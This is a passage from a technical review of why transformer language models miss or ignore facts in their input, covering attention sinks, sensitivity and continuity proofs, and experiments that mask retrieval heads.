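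This helps explain why Gemini was better at copying the first digit than the last. But the limit treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the routing part of a head's response. A token with many paths may also have little influence if each path carries little weight. Trained models can also learn to attend strongly to recent tokens. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this, together with the advantage of early tokens, explains why models often retrieve facts at the start or end of a long text more easily than facts in the middle.

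### Sinks as protection

Attention sinks can slow this blending. In the example with a residual connection, suppose each day puts 0.9 of its attention weight on a sink whose value is zero and splits the rest between the two days in the same proportion as before. After one layer, the days' vectors are (1.1, 1.01) and (1.1, −1.01). After ten layers, the second entry is 0.43 times the first in size, compared with 0.0025 times without the sink.

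In their 2025 study of attention to the first token, Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks for this reason. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker that serves as the sink. Gemma's final vectors were also more alike without the marker, and increasingly so as the prompt got longer.

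But removing the marker gives Gemma unfamiliar input, so some of these effects may be unrelated to blending. A comparison of small models trained on texts of different lengths avoids this problem. Models trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many, though all reached similar losses. This fits the idea that longer inputs require more protection against blending, but the sinks could also have formed for another reason that depends on length.

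Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, tested whether more even attention makes tokens more alike. They prove that it doesn't have to, because a head's value and output matrices can push vectors apart faster than attention blends them. In Llama-3-8B, these matrices lowered the average similarity between tokens, but attention then raised it by slightly more. Replacing the model's attention weights with equal ones raised it much further. About half the heads met a condition under which more even attention increases similarity, and few met the condition for the opposite effect.

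A head could also avoid blending by having each token attend only to itself. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B put at least 40% of their attention on the token itself. They argue that sinks are more common because sinks usually need smaller parameters. In a simplified case with 1,000 tokens, the usual training penalty on large parameters is about 32 times as high for query and key matrices that make tokens attend to themselves as for those that produce a sink.

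A sink that keeps "greatest" from affecting other positions can also keep "Thursday" from affecting them. The sink preserves the difference between "Thursday" and "Monday" at their own positions, but another head must still carry the right day to the answer.

### Contextual collapse in trained models

In *TIDE*, a paper from Apple, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of tokens that a trained model barely distinguishes. They define a pair $u$ and $v$ as collapsed at a layer if their vectors, averaged over many contexts, are no more than $\delta$ apart:

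$$\|h_u-h_v\|\le\delta$$

One experiment measured the distance between the vectors of paired tokens placed in the same template sentences, using a Llama-type model with a billion parameters. The pairs included "their" and "there", the drug names "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", and numbers such as 1847 and 1851. The distance was close to zero in most layers and grew only in the last few. The vectors for numbers stayed close even in the final layer.

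A feed-forward layer can fail to separate two tokens whose representations are only $\delta$ apart. If the task requires outputs that are $C$ apart, and the layer magnifies differences by at most a factor of $\Lambda$, its error on at least one of the tokens must be at least $(C-\Lambda\delta)/2$. With $C=2$, $\Lambda=5$ and $\delta=0.1$, this minimum is 0.75. A large enough $\Lambda$ would remove this minimum error but would also magnify other small differences.

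Jaiswal and colleagues write that once the middle layers erase the distinction between two tokens, it can't be recovered. Their measurements suggest that these layers had not erased it. The sentences in each comparison differed in only one token, so if the vectors at that position had become identical, no later layer could have separated them there. The paper also reports raw distances, which depend on the length of the vectors, so if the vectors grow from layer to layer, the same relative difference will look smaller in the early layers. Small distances in the middle layers may still make it harder for heads there to distinguish two years, but the paper doesn't measure those heads' keys or values.

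At every layer, the proposed remedy adds a vector that depends only on the token's identity. This increased the distances, most of all for numbers, and in the largest version raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 61.4% to 63.7%. Much of the benefit could come from better training of rare tokens rather than from separating collapsed pairs, because in a smaller version the loss fell by 0.70 on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.07 on the most common tenth. The benchmarks didn't include edits that replace one number with another in a supplied document.

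### Evidence from hallucinated answers

No study seems to have directly measured how similar keys or values are in hallucinated answers. The closest study is *ROT* (2026), which examines vision-language models as they describe images. It compares the internal vector of each generated token with one vector that summarizes the text so far and another that summarizes the image. Vectors for tokens that named objects not in the image were less similar to both summaries than vectors for other tokens were.

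The vectors of hallucinated words don't show whether the keys and values of the evidence had collapsed, because they belong to words the model generated. This holds even though we might expect those vectors to be more similar to the context if too much blending with it caused the hallucinations. A direct test would change "Thursday" to "Monday" in many notes and record the keys and values at that word in the attention heads that normally move the weekday to the answer. If collapse causes the error, the edit should change those keys and values less in notes where the model keeps its old answer than in notes where it switches to Monday.

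## Proofs that some input changes must be ignored

Several proofs cover every head and feed-forward layer together, so they apply to the whole model, unlike the limits on a single head. They show that, under certain assumptions, some changes to the input can have only a small effect on the output, whatever the model learned in training.

### One token among many

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) considered a transformer in which every position can attend to every other. Replacing any one of the $n$ input tokens except the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most $K/n$, where $K$ depends on the model's parameters but not on $n$.

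As with dispersion, bounded scores limit every attention weight to order $1/n$. In the first layer, a changed token therefore moves the vectors at other positions by an amount of order $1/n$. The vector at its own position may change a lot, because the residual connection carries the new token forward. In the second layer, the last position attends to that vector with a weight of order $1/n$, so its effect is also of order $1/n$. The other vectors each moved by about $1/n$ and their weights add up to at most 1, so their combined effect is of order $1/n$ too. The same argument applies to each later layer, although $K$ grows with each one. The proof also assumes that the other steps in each layer magnify small differences by at most a fixed factor.

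Hahn's main example is parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the correct answer but barely changes a transformer's final vector when the string is long. The model's confidence in its answer must therefore approach 50% as strings get longer. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, avoids this limit because it can flip its state at every 1.

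The bound limits confidence rather than accuracy. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a two-layer transformer that answers parity correctly at every length. Its first attention layer averages the bits to find the share of 1s, and a feed-forward layer marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s. Two heads in the second layer, one favouring odd positions and the other even ones, then determine whether the marked position is odd. For an input of 100 positions and a typical choice of parameters, the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.50004. Always picking the more likely answer therefore gives the correct result, but random sampling would be wrong almost half the time.

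### Average sensitivity

Hahn's bound applies equally to parity and to a much easier question, whether the first bit is a 1. In both cases a single flip can change the answer. Average sensitivity separates them by counting how many flips would do so:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{i: f(x)\ne f(x^{\oplus i})\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the correct answer for string $x$, $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped, and the sum runs over all $2^n$ strings of length $n$. For strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and 1 for the first-bit question. It is about 8 for the question of whether most bits are 1s, because flipping a bit changes the answer only when the other 100 bits split evenly between 0s and 1s, which happens about 8% of the time.

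*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) showed why functions with high average sensitivity, such as parity, are hard to learn. To answer parity confidently on long strings, a transformer has to magnify a very small difference. The normalization step can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which can be tiny. But a slight change to the model's parameters usually increases the spread and removes most of the magnification. Good parameter settings are therefore sharp minima, where the loss is low but rises steeply nearby, so training has trouble finding them.

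For a model whose answers are +1 and −1, they prove that a small random change to the parameters changes the output on long inputs by a mean squared amount of at least about $\mathrm{as}_n/n$, or slightly less for models with narrow vectors. For parity, $\mathrm{as}_n/n$ equals 1, which is the same squared error as always answering 0. For the first-bit and majority questions, it falls towards zero as the input grows. The smaller the change to the parameters, the longer the inputs may have to be for the bound to hold.

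Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In training runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell. These results concern models in which every position can attend to the whole input. They describe the loss around a solution rather than the path training takes.

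Finding the day of the budget meeting is more like the first-bit question than parity because only one word matters, so average sensitivity gives no reason to expect a failure. It does suggest that models will have trouble with a chain of nested negations, where each added "not" reverses the meaning.

A stricter requirement rules out even the first-bit question. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, require one fixed model to answer with at least a fixed margin at every length. They prove that when normalization includes the small constant that real models add to the denominator, only yes-or-no functions of the bits whose answer never changes can qualify. Without that constant, functions such as parity and the first-bit question still occupy zero volume in parameter space. Transformers do learn the first-bit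 question at ordinary lengths, so a proof about unlimited lengths is a poor guide to what a model can learn at any particular length.

### The continuity theorem

Most chatbots are decoder-only models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Hahn's argument doesn't carry over directly to these models, because the second position may give half its attention weight to a changed first token, however long the text is. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for decoder-only models in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*.

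For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that if two prompts of the same length differ in at most that fraction of their tokens, no next-token probability differs by more than $\varepsilon$. The fraction depends on the model and the tolerance, but not on the prompts' length or content. The theorem has three main premises.

The positional encoding must be bounded, meaning that the numbers that represent position stay within a fixed range in texts of any length. Otherwise attention scores could grow with the length of the text, and one token could keep a large weight however many other tokens there were. Rotary encoding, which the Llama models use, meets this condition.

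Both prompts must end in the same token, because the residual connection carries the last token straight into the vector used to predict the next token.

Finally, the changed tokens must be a small enough fraction of the prompt. Changing "Thursday" to "Monday" in a folder of emails might qualify, but the same change in a nine-word note probably wouldn't.

The proof follows the two prompts through the layers. Because the scores are bounded, the changed tokens can hold only a small share of a position's weight if they are a small fraction of the tokens that position attends to. This condition can fail at early positions. If ten of 1,000 tokens change and all ten are among the first 20, they make up half of the tokens that position 20 attends to, but only 2% by position 500. The early positions with large changes are a small fraction of the text, so the next layer again receives two sequences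 that differ substantially in only a few places. Pasten and colleagues repeat this step for every layer and show that the final vectors stay close.

This proof only requires each step to be continuous, meaning that small enough changes in its input cause small changes in its output. Hahn's proof also requires a fixed limit on how much each step magnifies small differences.

A second result, the isolation theorem, concerns endless sequences. If a model eventually continues one sequence correctly with a fixed margin of confidence, it can't do the same for another that differs from it in infinitely many places but in too small a fraction of them. For example, no model that meets the premises can learn both an endless row of 0s and a row with 1s only at the square numbers. Such a model also can't learn every repeating pattern, because if it confidently continues a row of 0s, then for some large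 $k$ it must fail on a row with a 1 at every $k$th place.

In a test of repeating patterns, Llama-2-7B succeeded only up to a certain period. This limit rose when the model saw more repetitions. The theorem doesn't predict that improvement, because extra repetitions leave the fraction of 1s unchanged.

### A row of zeros and broken Python

Pasten and colleagues tested the continuity theorem on a row of 190 zeros, which the models had to continue. They changed randomly chosen zeros to ones, but never the last zero, and made 100 altered rows for each number of flips. With one flip, no model changed its next token in any of the 100 rows. With nine flips, almost all models still answered 0 in every row. Flips near the end had the most effect, and flips near the start had almost none.

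These results fit the theorem, but they are weak evidence of ignored input. A single 1 among 190 digits is no reason to expect another 1, so 0 is still the sensible continuation. A model that detected the flip would probably give the same answer as one that didn't.

The second test used edits that changed the correct answer. Pasten and colleagues took 100 Python functions and made two versions of each that differed in one token. One version was valid, and the other had a syntax error, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. After seeing two solved examples, the model had to answer 1 if the code would compile and 0 if it wouldn't. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer in 21% of pairs, and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, in none. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models changed their answers more often.

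Llama may have failed some pairs because one token in a long prompt is too small a change to matter, but the theorem doesn't necessarily show this. Its fraction $\delta$ has to work for every prompt the model could receive. If a one-token edit substantially changes Llama's probabilities in even one pair, $\delta$ must be smaller than that edit's share of the prompt. The theorem then guarantees nothing about other edits of the same relative size, including those that Llama missed. Pasten and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may exceed the theoretical threshold, and argue that similar behaviour can appear above it.

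Phi-4's failures don't have this problem, since it never changed its answer, but they have other possible explanations. The model may have given a default answer to every question of this kind, or it may have read the incorrect token but failed to identify it as a syntax error. One way to check is to ask it to copy the altered line. If it copied "for" from one version and the equals sign from the other, that would show that the token can affect its output in a prompt of that length. Adding valid code to the functions while keeping the same error would show whether the fraction of the input that changed matters.

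### How small a change must be

The thresholds for real models are unknown, but the evidence suggests they can be very small. With the average score gap in the Gemma models discussed earlier, a head could give one token among 190 as much as 61% of its weight. Models can retrieve a planted fact from very long neutral filler, so changing a few tokens among tens of thousands can change their answers. The continuity theorem still holds for such a model if it meets the premises, but only when a smaller fraction of the tokens changes.

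A useful threshold would have to come from the parameters of a particular trained model. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm for this. In the paper, a string $s$ overwhelms a model if, for a fixed final token $q$, the model gives the same output on $s+t+q$ for every added text $t$ up to a given length.

The algorithm computes an upper limit on how much any next-token score can vary across all allowed versions of $t$, and the top-scoring token's lead over the runner-up. If the limit is less than half the lead, the top token can't change. With a lead of 4, for example, the top score could fall by 1.9 and the runner-up's could rise by 1.9 without changing their order. Computing the limit requires calculating the largest share of attention that the added text could receive. A longer $s$ usually reduces that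 share, because attention is divided among more fixed tokens.

Stambler and colleagues tried this on a one-layer model trained on news articles. They tested only a restricted version, in which the added text was a passage from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea* with its tokens in any order. The fixed string was up to 500 tokens of news, random characters or a repeated "what is it". The algorithm found cases in which no reordering of the passage could change the model's next token. In the note with two meetings, swapping the days is also a reordering, so such a certificate for that note would prove that the model couldn't answer both versions correctly. For models with more layers, the calculated limits are too loose to be useful.

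The continuity theorem implies that such strings exist for many larger models. If a model eventually learns to continue a sequence, then for any fixed length of added text, a long enough stretch of that sequence will overwhelm the model. But the theorem doesn't give the length of that stretch, which could exceed the model's maximum input length.

Hahn proved a similar result for hard attention, in which each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. Fixing a small share of the tokens in the right way can make the heads attend to those tokens, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the others, even in very long inputs. A hard-attention model therefore cannot compute parity on very long inputs, but it can do some searches for a single token. For example, it can check whether a string contains a 0, because one head can attend to a 0 wherever it occurs.

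### Ways around the proofs

Each proof depends on assumptions that don't hold for some model designs. An unbounded positional encoding can keep a token's weight from shrinking as the input gets longer. Normalization without the small constant in its denominator can magnify an arbitrarily small difference to full size, though real models include the constant to avoid dividing by zero.

The continuity theorem also does not cover multiplying attention scores by $\log n$, as in the scaled softmax described earlier. Chiang and Cholak applied this scaling to the first-bit question. Models trained on ten-bit strings did little better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings, but with scaling they answered perfectly. In Hahn and Rofin's analysis, scaling did not make parity learnable, because parity depends on every bit.

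When Pasten and colleagues replaced the softmax in existing models with the scaled version, the models changed their answers more often in the zeros test. Since 0 was still the sensible answer, this shows that the models became more sensitive to the input but not that they used it better.

Written reasoning can avoid the limits if its length grows with the input. To find parity, a model can write the running answer after each bit. Each step then depends on only two tokens, the previous answer and the next bit, so the step's average sensitivity stays low at any input length. Hahn and Rofin trained a model to do this and found little increase in sharpness even at about 300 bits. In theory, a fixed number of reasoning steps doesn't avoid the limits, because a model with more layers could do the same work, and the continuity theorem covers any fixed number of layers.

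In practice, reasoning helped with the Python test, but OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two older reasoning models, still failed to change their answers in at least 20% of pairs. Pasten and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning doesn't always overcome the limits of continuity, but the other explanations for a failed syntax check apply here too.

### Seven theories compared with trained models

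In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learn. They classified 19 tasks as easy or hard under each theory, then ran three experiments. In the first, they trained small transformers on inputs of up to 256 items. In the second, they trained models on up to 32 items and tested them on up to 256. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. The table shows how many predictions were correct.

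| Theory | How it represents a transformer | Small models | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head picks one earlier position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with gates that can count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
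| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | A limited flow of information from earlier to later tokens | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Average sensitivity as a barrier to learning | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

No theory explained all the results, and even the higher scores can be misleading. The pretrained models failed 15 of their 17 tasks, so predicting that every task was hard would have been more accurate than any of the seven theories in that experiment. Altabaa and colleagues also found that predictions of difficulty were more reliable than predictions of ease. A proof that some transformer can do a task doesn't show that training will produce one that does.

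The sensitivity theory applies only to yes-or-no functions of random bits. It predicted difficulty for just one task, parity, and that prediction held in all three experiments. Its only errors were on tasks that models failed even though the theory didn't rule them out, such as adding binary numbers.

Several other theories predicted that parity would be hard, but Altabaa and colleagues think sensitivity comes closest to the real cause. Their small models reached only 50% to 59% accuracy on the training data, even with strings of eight bits and 65,536 training examples. The failure points to a problem with training, because the shrinking influence of one token can't be the main obstacle at that length. Hahn and Rofin did get some models to learn parity on longer strings, which suggests that parity is hard to learn but not impossible.

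The task closest to finding a day in a note was returning the item at a given position in a list. Small transformers learned it at every length tested, up to 256 items, but none of the pretrained models solved it at 128. A general limit of the architecture is therefore unlikely to explain those failures. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the way models split text into tokens, their training data and the training process also matter. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at 128 items.

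## The heads that carry facts from the input to the answer

Despite these limits, models do find single facts in long inputs, mostly using a small share of their attention heads. When researchers switch those heads off, models get facts wrong even though the input still contains them.

### How a head copies a word

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If token B follows token A and A appears again later, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined these heads by this behaviour rather than by their parameters.

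*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) explains that the copying takes two layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head gives each position information about the token before it. In the note "The budget meeting is on Thursday", the vector at "Thursday" then also records that "on" came just before. If the model begins its answer with "The budget meeting is on", the induction head in the later layer forms a query at "on" that matches keys recording a preceding "on". The head attends to "Thursday" and passes on its value, which raises the score of "Thursday" as the next token.

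The head matches on the word before the day but takes its content from the day itself. Changing "Thursday" to "Monday" should therefore leave the attention weight about the same and change only what the head passes on. A note with two meetings is harder, because "on" comes before both days. The head has to match several recent tokens, including "budget", or it will divide its attention between the two days.

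In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other induction heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens and help with word-by-word translation. When they switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The token-copying heads were vital for copying nonsense strings, so a model is probably more likely to fail to copy an order number than a weekday.

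### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from anywhere in a long input. They planted a sentence in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text, asked a question about it, and recorded every head's attention while the model wrote its answer. A head gets credit for a token of the planted sentence if its largest attention weight falls on that token just as the model writes the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the planted sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies in this way, then

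$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

If the planted sentence is "The budget meeting is on Thursday" and the head copies three of its six tokens, the score is 0.5. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average reached 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Further-trained versions of a model used nearly the same retrieval heads as the original, so these heads form during the first, general stage of training.

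One planted sentence said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads masked (switched off), a model's answer mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking the top 50 heads pushed every model's score on the planted-sentence test below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

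Wu and colleagues also gave Mistral-7B exam questions and math problems. Masking retrieval heads barely affected the model's performance when it gave only a final answer, but made it much worse when the model reasoned in writing, which requires going back to the question and to earlier steps.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

The retrieval score requires the attended token and the written token to be the same, so it misses heads that attend to one token and write a different one. The NoLiMa benchmark tests this kind of retrieval. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an example in which the input says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The answer is "Yuki", but a head might find it by attending to "Opera House".

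Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead measure how much a head's output from each position $j$ adds to the score of the correct answer token $y$:

$$\phi_j=a_j\,(v_jW_O)\cdot u_y$$

Here $u_y$ is the column for $y$ in the model's final matrix. A head's rating is the total for the planted sentence minus the total for an equally long stretch of average text elsewhere in the input. In their illustration, one head gives the relevant words a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the answer's score, while another gives them a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3.

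On NoLiMa, Qwen3-8B normally scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Masking the 50 highest-rated heads lowered this to 0.000, while masking the 50 heads that ranked highest on the older score lowered it only to 0.292. Masking the first set left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts about as good as before, so the model hadn't simply stopped working.

As a control, Gema and colleagues masked heads that also push up the correct answer, but mainly from text outside the planted sentence. Scores stayed near normal, which suggests that removing heads that push up the correct answer isn't enough by itself to lower scores. In Gemma-3-27B, however, a version of the method that used only attention weights picked heads whose masking did more damage than masking those picked by the new method. For images, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) finds that masking heads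 that both attend to the evidence and write the answer does more consistent damage than masking heads that do only one.

### Recent ablations and their controls

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, use retrieval heads as a search tool. They choose the heads by how strongly each one attends from the words of a question to the answer in the text. Their system stores only these heads' keys for a long text, then uses the heads to select 2,048 tokens for the model to reread for each question. To test whether the model itself depends on these heads, they masked them while the model read whole inputs of 32,000 tokens, and compared the results with those from masking random sets of heads in the same layers.

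*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports a similar test with a planted fact. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues extended the method to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, using questions about long documents and slides. The table gives scores out of 100. For *HeadMem*, the last column is the median over the random sets.

| Model and test | Heads masked | No masking | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
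|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed long-text tasks | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same tasks | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same tasks | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| OLMo-2, planted fact | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, planted fact | 58 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, long documents | Four sets combined | 48.2 | 5.7 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, slides | Four sets combined | 71.2 | 8.9 | 52.6 |

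Masking random heads can also do damage. In Llama, masking 64 random heads lowered the score by 34 points, almost half of the 75 points lost when the detected heads were masked. Three of the 23 random sets of 16 heads did at least as much damage as the detected set. Ma and colleagues traced the damage from the five most damaging random sets to two heads in layer 8 that their detection had missed. Masking one of these alone lowered the score by 17 points. A list of retrieval heads can therefore leave out heads that the task needs.

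Li and colleagues scored each head in Qwen3-VL by its attention from the question to the evidence, whether text or image, minus its attention from a meaningless "N/A" to the same evidence. They then masked the top 5%, or 58 heads. The heads found on short inputs were also essential on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, where masking them cut accuracy to 9.1% for planted text and 0% for planted images. Masking the heads found on long inputs cut both accuracies to 0% on short inputs.

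In the image task, the model chooses among candidate pictures, so even a guess should sometimes be right. A score of exactly 0% suggests that masking also stopped the model from giving usable answers. A narrower test helps with this problem. The researchers left the heads running but blocked their attention from the question and answer to the evidence, and performance still fell substantially.

Text and image retrieval shared about half of their top heads on average. When the researchers showed the planted sentence as an image of text, the overlap with ordinary text retrieval was 79%, so the heads depend more on the content of the evidence than on whether it is an image.

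### How models fail without these heads

Masking retrieval heads causes other errors besides missing facts. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, collected answers from models with these heads masked. The models lost track of names in the prompt and of their own reasoning, and they broke instructions about format. The prompts in the training data averaged only 64 tokens, so these heads matter in short inputs too. Qwen3-VL sometimes wrote "Not enough information provided" even though the prompt contained the diagram it needed, and sometimes invented evidence.

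*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval-transition heads, which attend to a word in one language as the model writes its translation in another. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads for English output were also among the top 15 retrieval heads. Masking 25 heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its average score on math problems in four languages from 60.7 to 52.0 when the heads were random, 38.9 when they were retrieval heads, and 6.7 when they were retrieval-transition heads.

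On German exam questions, much of the damage from masking retrieval-transition heads was to the model's ability to write German, so the larger drop doesn't mean that these heads carry more facts. Patel and colleagues had another model sort Qwen2.5-7B's new errors into fluent answers that missed the needed information and answers that collapsed into nonsense or repetition. Collapse made up 13% of the errors on these questions after they masked retrieval heads and 64% after they masked retrieval-transition heads.

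### What ablation proves

These experiments show that models need retrieval heads to use facts in their input, and that other heads can't fully replace them. They don't show that ordinary hallucinations, where nobody has switched the heads off, happen because the heads failed. The heads may have passed on "Thursday" correctly before later layers made "Tuesday" the more likely output.

Wu and colleagues also examined errors that occurred without masking. When models invented answers, retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. When models copied from the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to that passage. As with the inert image tokens, attention to the first token could be a result of the error rather than its cause, because once a model has begun to write "Golden Gate Bridge", nothing in the input text matches it.

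Activation patching could test whether an error comes from the retrieval heads or from another part of the model. Suppose the input says Thursday but the model answers Tuesday. Researchers could find a rewording of the question that the model answers correctly, then copy the retrieval heads' outputs from that run into the failed one. If the answer changed to Thursday, the heads' missing output would be enough to explain that error. If the model still answered Tuesday, the fault would probably be elsewhere.

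### Evidence that shares no word with the question

Explaining a natural failure also requires a reason why a working head would miss the evidence. One possible reason is that many of these heads match words. Ma and colleagues showed models a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much attention each head gave, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. The average was 0.195 for the 16 detected heads in Llama and 0.023 for the rest. In Qwen2.5, the detected heads mostly attended to the matching word itself rather than the word after it.

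A note might contain the sentence "The budget meeting is on the same day as the staff lunch" and, several pages later, the line "Lunch for staff: Thursday". If the question is "When is the budget meeting?", a search for the question's words finds the first sentence but not the second, which shares no words with the question. The head's query doesn't match the key at "Thursday", so the head gives that position almost no weight, even though the value there may be clear and the head's output matrix may be able to turn it into the right answer. The model needs a second search, for "staff lunch", based on what the first one found.

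*HeadMem* fails in this way on a task where each variable in a chain takes its value from the one before. The question gives the value, which appears only in the first of five statements. The 2,048 tokens that the heads selected never included all five statements. On texts of 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 35.8 with the heads' selection and 98.8 when the researchers added the missing statements, so it could follow the chain when it had all of them.

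However, *HeadMem* reads each question separately from the text and searches only once. A model that reads both together can use the result of one layer's search in the next layer, or write down an intermediate step and search again. With the whole text, Llama scored 96.0 on these chains at 32,000 tokens, but only 60.8 at 128,000, so shared words matter less to the full model than to the search tool. Failed matches may not explain the whole gap between 60.8 and 98.8, because the selection also removed nearly all of the competing text.

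The heads can also match text by meaning, not just by identical words. On NoLiMa, with inputs of 8,000 tokens, the 16 heads selected the planted sentence 73% of the time. Selecting 2,048 tokens at random, about a quarter of the text, would find it roughly 25% of the time, and a standard keyword search found it 16% of the time. The two strongest heads alone found it 37% of the time, so the weaker heads seem to do much of the matching by meaning. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, all 16 heads together found it only 8% of the time.

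Finding the right sentence often wasn't enough to answer the question. At 8,000 tokens, Llama scored only 34.8 with the selected text, so it must have failed on more than half of the questions for which it had the right sentence. In the Dresden example, a model can retrieve the sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House but fail to use its stored knowledge that the building is in Dresden.

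### Training against a masked copy

Ma and Okazaki turned ablation into a training method called RetMask. For each prompt, the normal model writes one answer and a copy with its retrieval heads masked writes another. Training then makes the normal model more likely to produce the first kind of answer and less likely to produce the second, without anyone having to judge which answer is better.

The training raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. The same training with random heads masked reached 47.04, so most of the gain came from the choice of heads. Scores for writing answers with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and scores for ranking passages by relevance rose from 13.73 to 18.16, but both remained low. Simple recall of planted facts barely changed, from 95.13 to 95.44, but it had little room to improve.

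Other models gained less. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 44.73 to 45.62, slightly below the 45.86 it reached with random masking. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 1.8 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.6 at 64,000. Ma and Okazaki found that models gained more when a few heads did most of the retrieval. This makes sense because masking a few heads then removes more of what the training is meant to reinforce. But the training objective compares whole answers and doesn't refer to any head, so the higher scores alone don't show that the retrieval heads became stronger.

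## Evidence that reaches the model but does not decide the answer

A retrieval head can copy "Thursday" from the note to the position where the model writes its answer, but the model may still answer Tuesday. Other components also add to each word's score, so the head's contribution may be too small to change the answer. Suppose the head adds 3 points to "Thursday", other components add 4 points to "Tuesday", and "Monday" has a score of 0. If these are the only possible answers, their probabilities are 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01. If we change the day in the note to Monday, the 3 points go to "Monday" and its probability rises to 0.27, but the model still answers Tuesday.

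If the heads had never read the day, the model would print the same answers, but the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Monday" would not change. The probabilities can therefore show whether the model missed the evidence or something else outweighed it. Many studies use less direct tests, such as reading the fact from the model's internal vectors or switching off the heads that favour the wrong answer.

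### A key-value task with distracting filler

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small open models prompts that assign words to keys. In one example, the prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler after each assignment, and ends by asking for KEY1. A harder version assigns three words in turn to the same key and asks for the first. There are about 50 candidate words, so a random guess is right 2% of the time. In the main tests, the filler also repeats the wrong word 12 times.

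They sort the errors with two margins. If $z(x)$ is the score of token $x$, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidates and $V$ is the right one, then

$$\text{gate margin}=\max_{v\in\mathcal{C}}z(v)-\max_{x\notin\mathcal{C}}z(x),\qquad \text{value margin}=z(V)-\max_{v\in\mathcal{C},\,v\ne V}z(v)$$

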